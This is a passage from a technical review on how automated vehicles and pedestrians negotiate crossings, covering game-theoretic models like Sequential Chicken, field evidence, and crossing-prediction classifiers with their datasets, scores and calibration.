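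Trautman's robot freezes because it does not predict that people will make room for it. People have learned that they don't need to make room for the car that always yields, so it has to stop. Predicting cooperation solves the robot's problem but could make the car's worse, because the car would rely on people giving way when they no longer do.

### Do people exploit automated vehicles?

There is little evidence from real streets. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes the clearest case, from trials of an automated minibus in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, some pedestrians just for fun. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews observations of people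 who met a car that appeared to be driverless. Most stepped out without hesitation, but they were more careful if the car drove aggressively.

Survey results are similar. *Wait or cross?* lists an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. But stated intentions are weak evidence of how people behave in the street, and the respondents may never have encountered an automated vehicle.

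Evidence that people exploit the robotaxis of 2025 and 2026 is mostly anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* claims that pedestrians in Phoenix are beginning to take advantage of them, but gives no counts. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that other cars dared to cut in front of the robotaxi because it did not compete for space. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites field research in which drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones and could exploit them by merging abruptly. The last two reports concern drivers, who risk much less in a collision than pedestrians do.

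Recordings of pedestrians are hard to interpret. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) examined dangerous encounters with automated vehicles in Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The pedestrians averaged 1.08 metres per second, while a model trained on encounters with human-driven cars predicted 2.17. They may have walked slowly because they were wary, or because they trusted the vehicle to wait. Model error may also explain some of the difference. A better test would compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings, and check whether the difference grows as people get used to robotaxis.

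Some robotaxis have become less cautious. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", in the words of one of its product directors. He said that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. This supports the view that too much caution can cause problems, but he did not say that pedestrians had been taking advantage of the cars' caution.

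### The rules of Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced Sequential Chicken, a model in which a vehicle and a pedestrian approach a conflict point along paths that cross at right angles. Each path is divided into squares. On each turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move one square (SLOW) or two (FAST). They cannot stop or swerve, and they can communicate only through their speed.

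In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox use a version in which the players crash if both are in square 0 or 1 at the same time. The crash region has two squares because a player moving FAST could jump over a single square.

The game measures every loss in seconds, so its main parameter is the number of seconds a player would give up to avoid a crash. In the examples below, this value is 100 seconds for both players, and a turn lasts 1 second. A SLOW turn covers half the distance of a FAST one, so the player loses half a second.

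Let v(y, x) be the losses that the two players should expect when the vehicle is y squares from the conflict point and the pedestrian is x squares away. Their choices lead to one of four new states:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle FAST | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Adding half a second for each player who chose SLOW makes the table an ordinary two-by-two game, and v(y, x) is its value at the Nash equilibrium. The equation is recursive, because each entry in the table is the value of another game one turn later. A computer solves it backwards, starting from the states in which the players have crashed or one has passed.

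### Three squares from the conflict point

Suppose both players are in square 3. If both choose FAST, they reach square 1 together and crash. If both choose SLOW, they reach square 2 together, and either speed takes them into the crash region on the next turn. They avoid a crash only by choosing different speeds. The faster player then reaches square 1 and passes first, and the slower one loses half a second.

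In the mixed equilibrium, each player yields (chooses SLOW) with a probability p that makes both speeds equally costly for the other:

100(1 − p) = 0.5 + 100p, so p = 49.75%.

The left side is the expected loss from FAST, which ends in a crash if the other player also chooses FAST. The right side is the expected loss from SLOW, which takes half a second longer and ends in a crash if the other player also chooses SLOW. Each player therefore chooses FAST or SLOW with nearly equal probability, and they crash about half the time.

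### Yielding as the players get closer

A tie is less dangerous further away because the players have more turns to break it. The table gives the probability that a player yields on the next turn when both are equally far away. It lists only odd distances because two players who start at an odd distance and keep choosing FAST stay at odd distances.

| Squares from the conflict point | Crash cost 100 s | Crash cost 3 s |
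|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 4% |
| 11 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 59% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% |

Soni and Fox describe this probability as rising gradually towards one half. With the higher crash cost, it rises somewhat above one half and then falls back. The crash cost mainly determines how early people start to yield, so researchers can estimate it from how close pedestrians come before slowing down.

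The tie ends once one player yields and the other does not. The player in front chooses FAST from then on and passes first.

With a crash cost of 100 seconds, two players who start 15 squares away crash in about one encounter in 280. Even with an infinite crash cost, they would crash in one in 610, because they can break a tie only by happening to choose different speeds and may run out of turns before they do. A real car in this position could stop, so the model overstates how often careful road users would collide.

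Fox and colleagues conclude that some chance of a collision must remain if position is the only signal. The pedestrian has a reason to yield only if the vehicle sometimes keeps going. If the vehicle always chose SLOW, she would always choose FAST, and the vehicle would lose every encounter.

However, this conclusion depends on which equilibrium the players choose. In another equilibrium, the vehicle always yields, the pedestrian always goes first, and they never crash. Fox and colleagues wanted a rule that two strangers could follow without any shared history, and identical strangers have no reason to agree on who should go first. But a pedestrian and a car are not identical, and traffic law can determine who has priority.

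### From board games to virtual reality

The model does not specify the penalty for a crash, so researchers have tried to infer it from people's behaviour. Camara, Romano and colleagues began with a board game. Eight pairs of players started ten squares from an intersection, and on each turn both secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2. In the first three games, the researchers asked them to imagine they were commuting and to cross quickly but avoid a collision. In the next three, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but if they crashed, neither won any.

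The fitted crash cost was close to zero in both versions. This makes sense because a player who risked a crash instead of coming second could lose only one chocolate. Camara, Romano and colleagues presented the study as a demonstration of their method and did not consider the setting realistic.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review the experiments that followed. When pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory, only 11% of their actions deviated from optimal play, but they behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated vehicle could hit them, the best-fitting crash penalty was nearly infinite. Camara and Fox consider the second result much closer to real life. Soni and Fox, however, write that the crash penalties implied by the earlier work,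 including those from virtual reality, were consistently lower than one would expect on a road.

### An experiment with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox then ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with people and a physical automated vehicle. They used OpenPodcar2, an open-source research vehicle that carries one passenger, and limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second for safety. They told pedestrians to place one foot on every floor tile, to slow them down by a similar ratio. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle.

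The vehicle tracked the pedestrian with a camera and predicted when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would clear it before the other arrived, the vehicle drove normally. Otherwise it played Sequential Chicken, choosing at random between full and half speed every half second with probabilities from the model. Soni and Fox set the model's crash penalty to 100 seconds, based on the earlier studies.

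A safety passenger had to hold down a handle to keep the vehicle moving and could stop it at once by letting go. Under the instructions, such a stop counted as the pedestrian's death and a failed crossing. The passenger stopped the vehicle this way three times, and each of the pedestrians involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator.

The tracking data contained 572 moments of conflict between pedestrian and vehicle. Pedestrians chose SLOW immediately in 26% of them. They eventually won 57% of the conflicts, and the vehicle won 43%. This split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each loss. The adjustment was meant to produce close contests and would push the result towards an even split whatever the pedestrians' attitude to risk.

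The change in yielding with distance is more informative. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded by 4 metres from the conflict point, but almost all had yielded before they reached it. The model reproduced this pattern well between 4 metres and 1 metre. Within 1 metre, it predicted that about half would yield at each decision, but nearly all did. Few pedestrians got that close without yielding, so this error hardly affects the overall fit.

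### What a crash cost of 3 seconds means

The best fit treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a value in the millions for real traffic. They offer several explanations. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second would hardly hurt anyone, and participants knew that the safety passenger could intervene. The model also counts a crash whenever the pedestrian and vehicle are both in the crash region, even if they do not touch, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a near miss.

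The model probably also underestimates how much time participants lost by yielding. It counts a SLOW turn as a loss of half a second, but a pedestrian who stopped had to wait for the vehicle to pass, and the vehicle took 5 seconds to move each metre. The fit depends mainly on the ratio of the crash penalty to this time loss. If the true loss were ten times larger, the same behaviour would imply a crash penalty of about 30 seconds.

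Another problem is that the fit assumes both players value a crash equally, whereas the vehicle played as if a crash were as bad as losing 100 seconds. Against such a cautious opponent, a pedestrian who considers a crash as bad as losing 3 seconds does best by never yielding. In square 3, for example, she loses 1.5 seconds on average by choosing FAST and 2 by choosing SLOW. Participants did yield, so either they had not worked out the vehicle's strategy or they cared more about a crash than the estimate suggests. The experiment shows that the shape of the model's yielding curve is realistic in slow encounters, but an engineer should not use the fitted value of a crash in a road vehicle.

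### May a vehicle threaten pedestrians?

The strategy requires a vehicle programmed to sometimes hit somebody rather than lose time. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical, and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They propose replacing the rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one. Suppose that deterring a pedestrian from stepping out takes an average penalty equivalent to losing 1 second. A crash as bad for her as losing a million seconds would provide this if it happened once in a million encounters, and so would an unpleasant experience as bad as losing 5 seconds in one encounter out of five. A fleet with a million such encounters a year would hit about one person a year under the first policy and nobody under the second.

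The unpleasant experience they have in mind is an invasion of personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, with the personal zone ending at 1.2 metres and the social zone at 3.6 metres. Camara and Fox explain these distances by who can prevent a collision. In what they call the trust zone, the vehicle is too close for the pedestrian to get out of its way but can still brake. When the vehicle moves at walking speed, the size of this zone matches Hall's social zone to within 4%.

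This reply works as arithmetic, but discomfort is hard to separate from danger. An automated car travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry road, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, needs about 9 metres to stop. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.35 metres per second needs 1.3 seconds to cross its width, and the car covers 13 metres in that time. When the car is between 9 and 13 metres away, she cannot get clear in time and depends entirely on it to brake. If it enters this zone to make her uncomfortable, a fault in its sensors or brakes could kill her. For someone who walks at 0.9 metres per second, the zone extends to 20 metres, so slow walkers face the greatest danger.

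Researchers also haven't shown that the milder penalty would be strong enough. Soni and Fox's estimate combines near misses and collisions in one number, and they suggest that future models should separate the two. Until researchers measure how many seconds of delay people would accept to avoid a close pass, a designer cannot know how often a vehicle would have to make one.

Other penalties don't require the vehicle to drive close to pedestrians. Camara and Fox mention horns, water jets and public displays that shame people who block a vehicle, but say that the legal status of deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is unclear. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* rejects water jets because they would be illegal and would eventually hit an innocent person. It prefers social pressure, such as having a remote operator ask the pedestrian over a loudspeaker to step away. Millard-Ball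 suggests that cities could instead fence off pavements and enforce jaywalking laws to keep cars moving, or accept slower cars and give pedestrians more of the street.

### Legal priority and unequal players

Designers may not let a vehicle gamble on going first where the law requires it to yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen cases in which Waymo cars drove past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo said that its cars might not stop if cars beside them did not yield. Fowler replied that California law requires them to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Fowler and added that robotaxis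 could encourage other drivers to stop by stopping conspicuously themselves.

Sequential Chicken suits places where neither side has clear priority, such as shared spaces and the pavements that delivery robots use. Even there, the standard version assumes a crash is equally bad for both players, although it is much worse for the pedestrian.

Researchers disagree about what happens without this assumption. Camara and Fox report that the weaker player yields more often. Soni and Fox write that the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same and the car yields less. The ordinary mixed equilibrium gives a third result. With both players in square 3, lowering only the car's loss from a crash from 100 to 3 seconds leaves its probability of yielding at about 50% but reduces the pedestrian's from 50% to 42%. This happens because her behaviour depends on the car's losses, as in the one-shot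 game. The result for unequal players therefore depends on how the modeller chooses between equilibria. Soni and Fox's experiment could not test that choice because their model treated both sides as equal.

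## Classifiers that predict whether a pedestrian will cross

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict who goes first. Unlike a game model, it does not need payoffs or a way to choose between equilibria. Some classifiers have only a few fitted parameters, while others are neural networks that process video and have more than 100 million.

### A boundary calculated by hand

The three-number classifier that Sun and colleagues trained is a support vector machine. It starts from the acceleration a car would need to reach the crossing point at exactly the same moment as the pedestrian. If the car is d metres from that point and moving at speed v, and the pedestrian will get there in T seconds, this acceleration is

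2(d − vT) / T².

If it is positive, the car would have to speed up to arrive with her, so at their present speeds she will be first. If it is negative, the car will be first. The classifier takes the two parts of the fraction as separate inputs, x₁ = T² and x₂ = 2(d − vT). A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two groups of cases with the widest margin. For pedestrians, Sun and colleagues obtained the line

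−0.0032x₁ + 0.0469x₂ + 0.2503 = 0.

The pedestrian goes first if the left side is positive and yields if it is negative.

If a pedestrian will reach the crossing point in 2 seconds and a car 20 metres from it is approaching at 10 metres per second, both would arrive together. Then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0 and the left side is 0.24, so the classifier predicts that she will go first. If the car is 15 metres away, x₂ = −10 and the left side is −0.23, so the classifier predicts that she will yield. The prediction changes when the car is about 17.5 metres away.

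The x₁ term contributes only −0.013 here, so the rule is essentially that the pedestrian goes first unless the car, at its present speed, would be more than 2.5 metres past the crossing point when she gets there. She therefore goes first in some encounters where the car would reach the crossing point before her if neither changed speed, presumably because some of the recorded drivers gave way.

The rule works only for pedestrians who are moving. T depends on the pedestrian's current speed and grows without limit as she slows to a stop, so the rule predicts that she will yield even if the car has stopped to let her cross. It is least useful for pedestrians standing at the kerb, whose decisions are the hardest to predict.

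The classifier's 95% accuracy is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues cut each encounter into several moments and labelled every moment with the final outcome. Their percentages are consistent with a test on 246 moments, or a multiple of that number, with 60% in the more common class. Always predicting that class would give 60% accuracy, so the classifier has learned a good deal. But they do not describe how they separated training data from test data, and if they divided the moments at random, the same encounter could supply both training and test cases.

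This overlap probably matters little, because such a small classifier cannot memorise individual encounters. A bigger problem is that an average over all moments includes late ones, when the pedestrian may already be walking out in front of the car. The average therefore doesn't show how often the classifier is right while the car still has plenty of time to respond.

Sun and colleagues also fitted a boundary for the car and used both boundaries to control a display on a virtual car. The display showed "WALK" or "DON'T WALK" when the pedestrian and the car both seemed about to yield or both seemed about to go. In a virtual reality test with 32 people, encounters in which the car yielded lasted 10.1 seconds on average without a display, 8.8 seconds with one that came on at 25 metres, and 7.6 seconds with one controlled by the classifier. The classifier switched the display on in all these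 trials, so its advantage over the fixed distance came only from timing.

### From video to a probability

A drone can measure distances and speeds from above, but a car has to judge a pedestrian from its own position. Video classifiers also use her appearance and surroundings. ADAPT, a model from Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, shows the usual steps:

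1. The program takes 16 consecutive frames, about half a second of video, with a box around the pedestrian in each.
2. It cuts out the image inside the box. It also takes maps of how far away things are and of which parts of the scene are road, pavement, vehicles or people.
3. It lists the coordinates of the box, the positions of the pedestrian's joints (her pose) and the car's speed.
4. One neural network converts the images into compact lists of numbers, and another does the same for the boxes, poses and speeds.
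5. Further layers combine these lists, a step called fusion, and give more weight to the inputs that seem most relevant to the case.
6. The last layer gives the probability that she will cross. The program counts 50% or more as "will cross".

The bounding boxes come with the dataset. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) note in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* that the boxes cover the pedestrian's whole body even when something hides part of it. A car's own detector will be less reliable, so published scores don't account for the detector's errors.

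Other models change the middle of this sequence. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) first forecasts the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed for the next two seconds. It then draws the past and forecast boxes onto the images before classifying them. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) replaces the images with numerical descriptions of the pedestrian, the surroundings and the car's motion. According to the paper, this makes the model lighter and less dependent on what the training images look like.

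*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) jointly predicts whether each pedestrian in a scene will cross. Its model gives every possible combination of predictions a penalty and picks the combination with the lowest. The penalty is low if the predictions suit each person's appearance, the people nearby and the surroundings. In one example, a pedestrian's appearance and movement gave a 36% chance of crossing, and her surroundings gave 22%. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of its probability. If both sources count equally, "crosses" has a total penalty of 1.02 + 1.51 = 2.53 and "does not cross" has 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, so the model correctly predicts that she will not cross.

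Landry and Akhloufi measured 0.2 seconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card, including the time to prepare the inputs but not to detect the pedestrian. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 2 metres in that time.

### JAAD, PIE and PSI

Most of these models learn from two sets of dashcam recordings. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, from North America and Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of video from Toronto, all in daylight and clear weather, with 1,842 annotated pedestrians. PIE includes the car's measured speed, while JAAD only has categories such as "decelerating" and "moving fast".

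In 2021, Kotseruba and colleagues published a benchmark for comparing models on the same task. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) describes the task as predicting from 16 frames whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. This delay between the last frame and the crossing or non-crossing is called the time to event.

JAAD comes in two versions. JAAD-behaviour contains mostly people trying to cross, and 402 of its 648 people cross, according to *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). JAAD-all adds everyone else in view, and only 490 of its 2,580 people cross. In PIE, 512 of the 1,842 people cross.

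Researchers usually call this task "intention prediction", but the data labels record only whether the pedestrian crossed, so someone who wants to cross but lets the car pass counts as a non-crosser.

PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent) comes closer to recording intention. Human drivers judged whether the pedestrians in its videos meant to cross and explained their judgements in words. The first version has 110 videos and the second has 204. The labels still record what observers thought, because nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended.

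### What the scores mean

Five measures are commonly used to evaluate these classifiers. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of predicted crossers who cross, and recall is the share of crossers that the model identifies correctly. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random crosser a higher score than a random non-crosser, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

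The table compares three models from 2026 with PCPA, the model that Kotseruba and colleagues introduced with their benchmark. The last row is calculated from the number of pedestrians who cross in each full dataset.

| Model | PIE: accuracy | PIE: F1 | PIE: AUC | JAAD-all: accuracy | JAAD-all: F1 | JAAD-all: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA (2021) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
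| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| ESIA | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ADAPT | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Always "will not cross" | 0.72 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 |

The models have clearly improved on PIE since 2021, but progress on JAAD-all is harder to judge. The PCPA figures come from Wu, Dang and colleagues, who report an F1 of 0.68 on JAAD-all, whereas Landry and Akhloufi report 0.57 and Rahman and colleagues report 0.52. These three values for one model differ by more than the scores of the three new models do, so the ranking of the new models means little.

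Class imbalance inflates some scores. A program that never predicts a crossing is correct for 81% of the people in JAAD-all. On JAAD-behaviour, where most people cross, a program that always predicts a crossing has an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.79 for ESIA and 0.83 for ADAPT.

The share of pedestrians who cross also affects the share of warnings that are false. On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ detects 88% of crossers, and 86% of its warnings are correct, which implies that it wrongly flags about 5.5% of non-crossers. If it had the same error rates in a city where only 5% of the pedestrians the car assesses are about to cross, 46% of its warnings would be correct.

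*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.90 on the first version of PSI and 0.78 on the second. The model uses no video. Its inputs are features such as gaze, hesitation and distance, some of them extracted from the written explanations, which a car would not have. The explanations may also reveal the answer, because they justify the judgements the model has to predict. When Ashayer and colleagues removed the group of inputs that includes a numerical summary of the text, F1 on the first version fell from 0.90 to 0.75. That group also describes the traffic, so the text may not account for the whole drop.

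### Four seconds ahead

One to two seconds of warning is enough for an emergency stop at low speed, but not for a gentle one. Braking from 36 km/h at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² takes 4 seconds. Vinkestijn and You found that only 7 of 40 papers on crossing prediction tested a model that far ahead. One of these models, CIPF (2023), had an F1 score of 0.84 when predicting 1 second ahead and 0.61 at 4 seconds.

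Part of the reason is that crossers and non-crossers still move in much the same way. Vinkestijn and You compared them in PIE 4 seconds before the event:

| Behaviour | Crossers | Non-crossers |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |

About 27% of the pedestrians in the 4-second test cases cross. The probability rises to 42% if we know only that a pedestrian's head is turned to the road, and falls to 14% if we know only that it is not. Movement towards the road raises the probability from 27% to only 32%. Head direction is therefore a much better early sign than movement, but a car that relied on it alone would still be wrong about most of the pedestrians it predicted would cross.

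A pedestrian who is still 4 seconds from crossing is harder to see, because she is often far away and her head may cover only a few pixels. Wu, Dang and colleagues list distance, poor light and people hidden behind traffic among the causes of their model's failures.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. GLANCE-LT, the system that Vinkestijn and You built, uses one to look for early signs of crossing. It arranges eight of the 16 frames in a single picture and marks the pedestrian with a red box. A written prompt asks whether she will cross in two to four seconds and lists seven things to check:

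- her head and gaze
- whether she is waiting
- how she is moving
- the crossing place
- the traffic light
- what other people are doing
- the car's recent speed

The vision-language model has to answer yes or no. Vinkestijn and You average the probability it assigns to "yes" with the output of TrEP, an older model that uses the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed. They fine-tuned the vision-language model on PIE and retrained TrEP on the same data. The table shows F1 on the part of PIE they held out for testing.

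| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP alone | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Vision-language model alone | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Both together | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The vision-language model performs worse than TrEP by itself, but adding it to the combination improves results at every horizon, so it provides information that bounding boxes and speeds don't. The gain at 4 seconds is modest, and performance still declines as the horizon lengthens.

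Vision-language models predict crossing much better after fine-tuning. Vinkestijn and You cite a test in which GPT-4V, a general model with no special training for the task, did worse than specialised models on JAAD. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that general models also did worse than a purpose-built one on virtual reality video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, but the best fine-tuned models beat it by 9% in accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

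### Recordings from other places

Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven models on one dataset and tested them on another. All of them did worse when moved between PIE and JAAD, and some did worse than random guesses based on the share of pedestrians who crossed. Models designed for pedestrians no longer outperformed general video classifiers. The researchers left out the car's speed because JAAD has no measurements of it, so differences in speed data cannot explain the drop in performance.

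Newer models have the same trouble. When Vinkestijn and You tested PIE-trained models on JAAD-behaviour at 4 seconds, TrEP's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Their own vision-language model reached 0.63, which they regard as evidence that it generalises better. But JAAD has only 59 test cases at this horizon, about 20 of them crossers, so the AUC could easily be off by 0.15. No model in the comparison had an F1 above 0.50 on these cases, while always answering "will cross" would give 0.51.

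Landry and Akhloufi propose a milder test. They train one model on PIE and JAAD-all together, without the car's speed as an input, and test it on each dataset separately. A car would likewise have to use one model everywhere. The F1 of TrajFusionNet+ falls from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on JAAD-all.

Removing speed explains part of this drop. Without speed but with separate training, the model scores 0.81 on PIE and 0.71 on JAAD-all, so joint training lowers the scores by another 0.04 and 0.06. Older models do worse under the same protocol. PCPA scores 0.69 and 0.50, and a 2022 model by Yang and colleagues predicts that everyone in JAAD-all will cross. Both datasets supply training examples, so the protocol does not test how a model performs in a city absent from its training data.

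### Whether the probabilities are right

A planner that weighs the risk of a collision against a delay needs probabilities that match real frequencies. Of 100 pedestrians to whom a model gives an 80% chance of crossing, about 80 should cross. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. It sorts predictions into groups by the model's confidence in its answer and averages the gaps:

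error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model assigns 80% confidence to a group of predictions but only 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

Models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in calibration. Gesnouin and colleagues trained each of their eleven models once on each of three datasets and averaged each model's three predictions. On JAAD-all, the averaged I3D and SPI-Net models had F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50, but their calibration errors were 0.09 and 0.22.

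The usual remedy for class imbalance can distort the predicted probabilities. Rahman and colleagues, like many others, weight each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its class. If they applied this to all of PIE, each crosser would count 1.80 times and each non-crosser 0.69 times. This makes the model less likely to miss crossers, but trains it as if half of all pedestrians crossed. When such a model gives a probability of 50%, the true figure for a PIE pedestrian is about 28%. An engineer can correct this by multiplying the odds by the real ratio of crossers to non-crossers, but that ratio varies from street to street.

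Ashayer and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a fitted number before converting it to a probability. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 88% into 73%. They report that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.31 to 0.19 on the second version of PSI. On the first version, the error stayed at about 0.36, although they describe the model as nearly calibrated.

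The 0.36 cannot be the true gap between predicted and actual crossing rates. The square of that gap cannot exceed the mean squared error of the same predictions, but 0.36² is 0.13 and the error was 0.093. Ashayer and colleagues seem to have compared the probability of crossing with the share of correct answers, which counts a confident and correct "will not cross" as a large error. When they used the model's confidence in its own answer, the errors were only 0.05 and 0.04. The mean squared error is a better measure of the effect of scaling. On the second version it fell from 0.214 to 0.188, compared with 0.25 for giving every pedestrian a 50% probability of crossing.

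They also let the model abstain when a case looked unlike its training data. Leaving out the 20% most unusual cases raised accuracy from 71% to 75% on the second version of PSI. A planner can use these abstentions to avoid relying on untrustworthy predictions, but the car still has to respond to the pedestrians the model leaves out.

### The vehicle-speed shortcut

The car's own speed is one of the most useful inputs, but also the most misleading. In the PIE dataset, most people who crossed did so when the car was stationary or slow. Azarmi and colleagues report that a model given only the car's speed achieves an F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.83. PCPA, which also uses video, bounding boxes and pose, has an F1 of 0.77. Azarmi and colleagues suggest that the speed-only model has learned to predict the behaviour of the driver, who can see the pedestrian and may already be braking.

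Vinkestijn and You's prompt experiments support this. They removed items from the prompt's list of seven things to check and fine-tuned the vision-language model again each time, keeping the pictures the same. The table gives the model's F1 on PIE without TrEP.

| Items in the prompt | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| All except the car's speed | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
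| Only the car's speed | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| None | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Vinkestijn and You designed the prompt to make the model take into account how people plan a crossing. A single sentence about the car's speed, for example that it slowed from 23 to 18 km/h, did at least as well as the full list. Each result comes from one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but removing speed lowered performance too much and too consistently for chance to explain. Head and gaze alone gave an F1 of 0.50 at 4 seconds, so the model can also use the pedestrian's behaviour.

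Landry and Akhloufi found a smaller effect. Removing speed as an input to TrajFusionNet+ lowered its recall on PIE from 88% to 76%, while precision hardly changed. This may understate how much the model relies on speed, because video also shows how fast the camera is moving. Vinkestijn and You estimated the car's speed from the images alone, and TrEP did just as well on PIE with these estimates as with the measured speeds.

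The shortcut can cause a large error in planning. Suppose drivers in the recordings brake for 80% of the people who are about to cross and for 20% of those who are not, and that 28% of people cross. A classifier will learn that the chance of crossing is 61% when the car brakes and 9% when it doesn't. If the pedestrians had already decided, braking had no effect on them, but a planner that treated these numbers as the effect of its own braking would predict that braking makes people about seven times as likely to cross.

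The error can also reinforce itself. If an automated car slows for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian, the predicted chance of crossing rises, which can lead the planner to slow further. If the car speeds up, the predicted chance falls, which makes speeding up look safe.

The second case is the dangerous one, and Azarmi and colleagues found signs of it. In 17 of their test cases, a pedestrian crossed even though the car was accelerating towards her. Five models, all of which used speed, each recognised between two and seven of these crossings. When the car had a green light and was turning into the road that the pedestrian was crossing, the models recognised 21% to 46% of 28 crossers. The samples are small, and these cases may be difficult for other reasons.

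Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This directs the model towards the interaction but does not remove the shortcut. If the pedestrian is standing still almost straight ahead, the distance shrinks at nearly the car's speed, so the new measure reveals the driver's braking just as clearly as speed did.

Omitting the car's motion would also be a mistake, because pedestrians respond to it. To separate their response from the driver's, researchers need encounters in which the car's speed does not depend on the pedestrian, as in Tian and colleagues' virtual reality experiment.

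## Pedestrian models learned by reinforcement learning

A classifier learns from recordings in which the driver may already have reacted to the pedestrian. In reinforcement learning, a simulated pedestrian instead learns by trying out actions in front of cars that the modeller controls. What it learns depends on its reward, which some modellers write themselves and others infer from recorded behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning).

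### Inferring rewards from near misses

*Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nasernejad, 2021) uses video from a congested intersection in Shanghai. Computer vision software extracted the paths of pedestrians and vehicles that nearly collided. Near misses show how people escape danger, which ordinary crossings rarely do.

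Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the probability of an action as proportional to exp(value), where the value includes the rewards that follow later. If pedestrians in one kind of conflict slow down in 88% of cases and walk on in 12%, slowing down must be worth about 2 points more than walking on, because 88/12 is about exp(2). The algorithm searches for a reward function that produces such differences across all the recorded situations.

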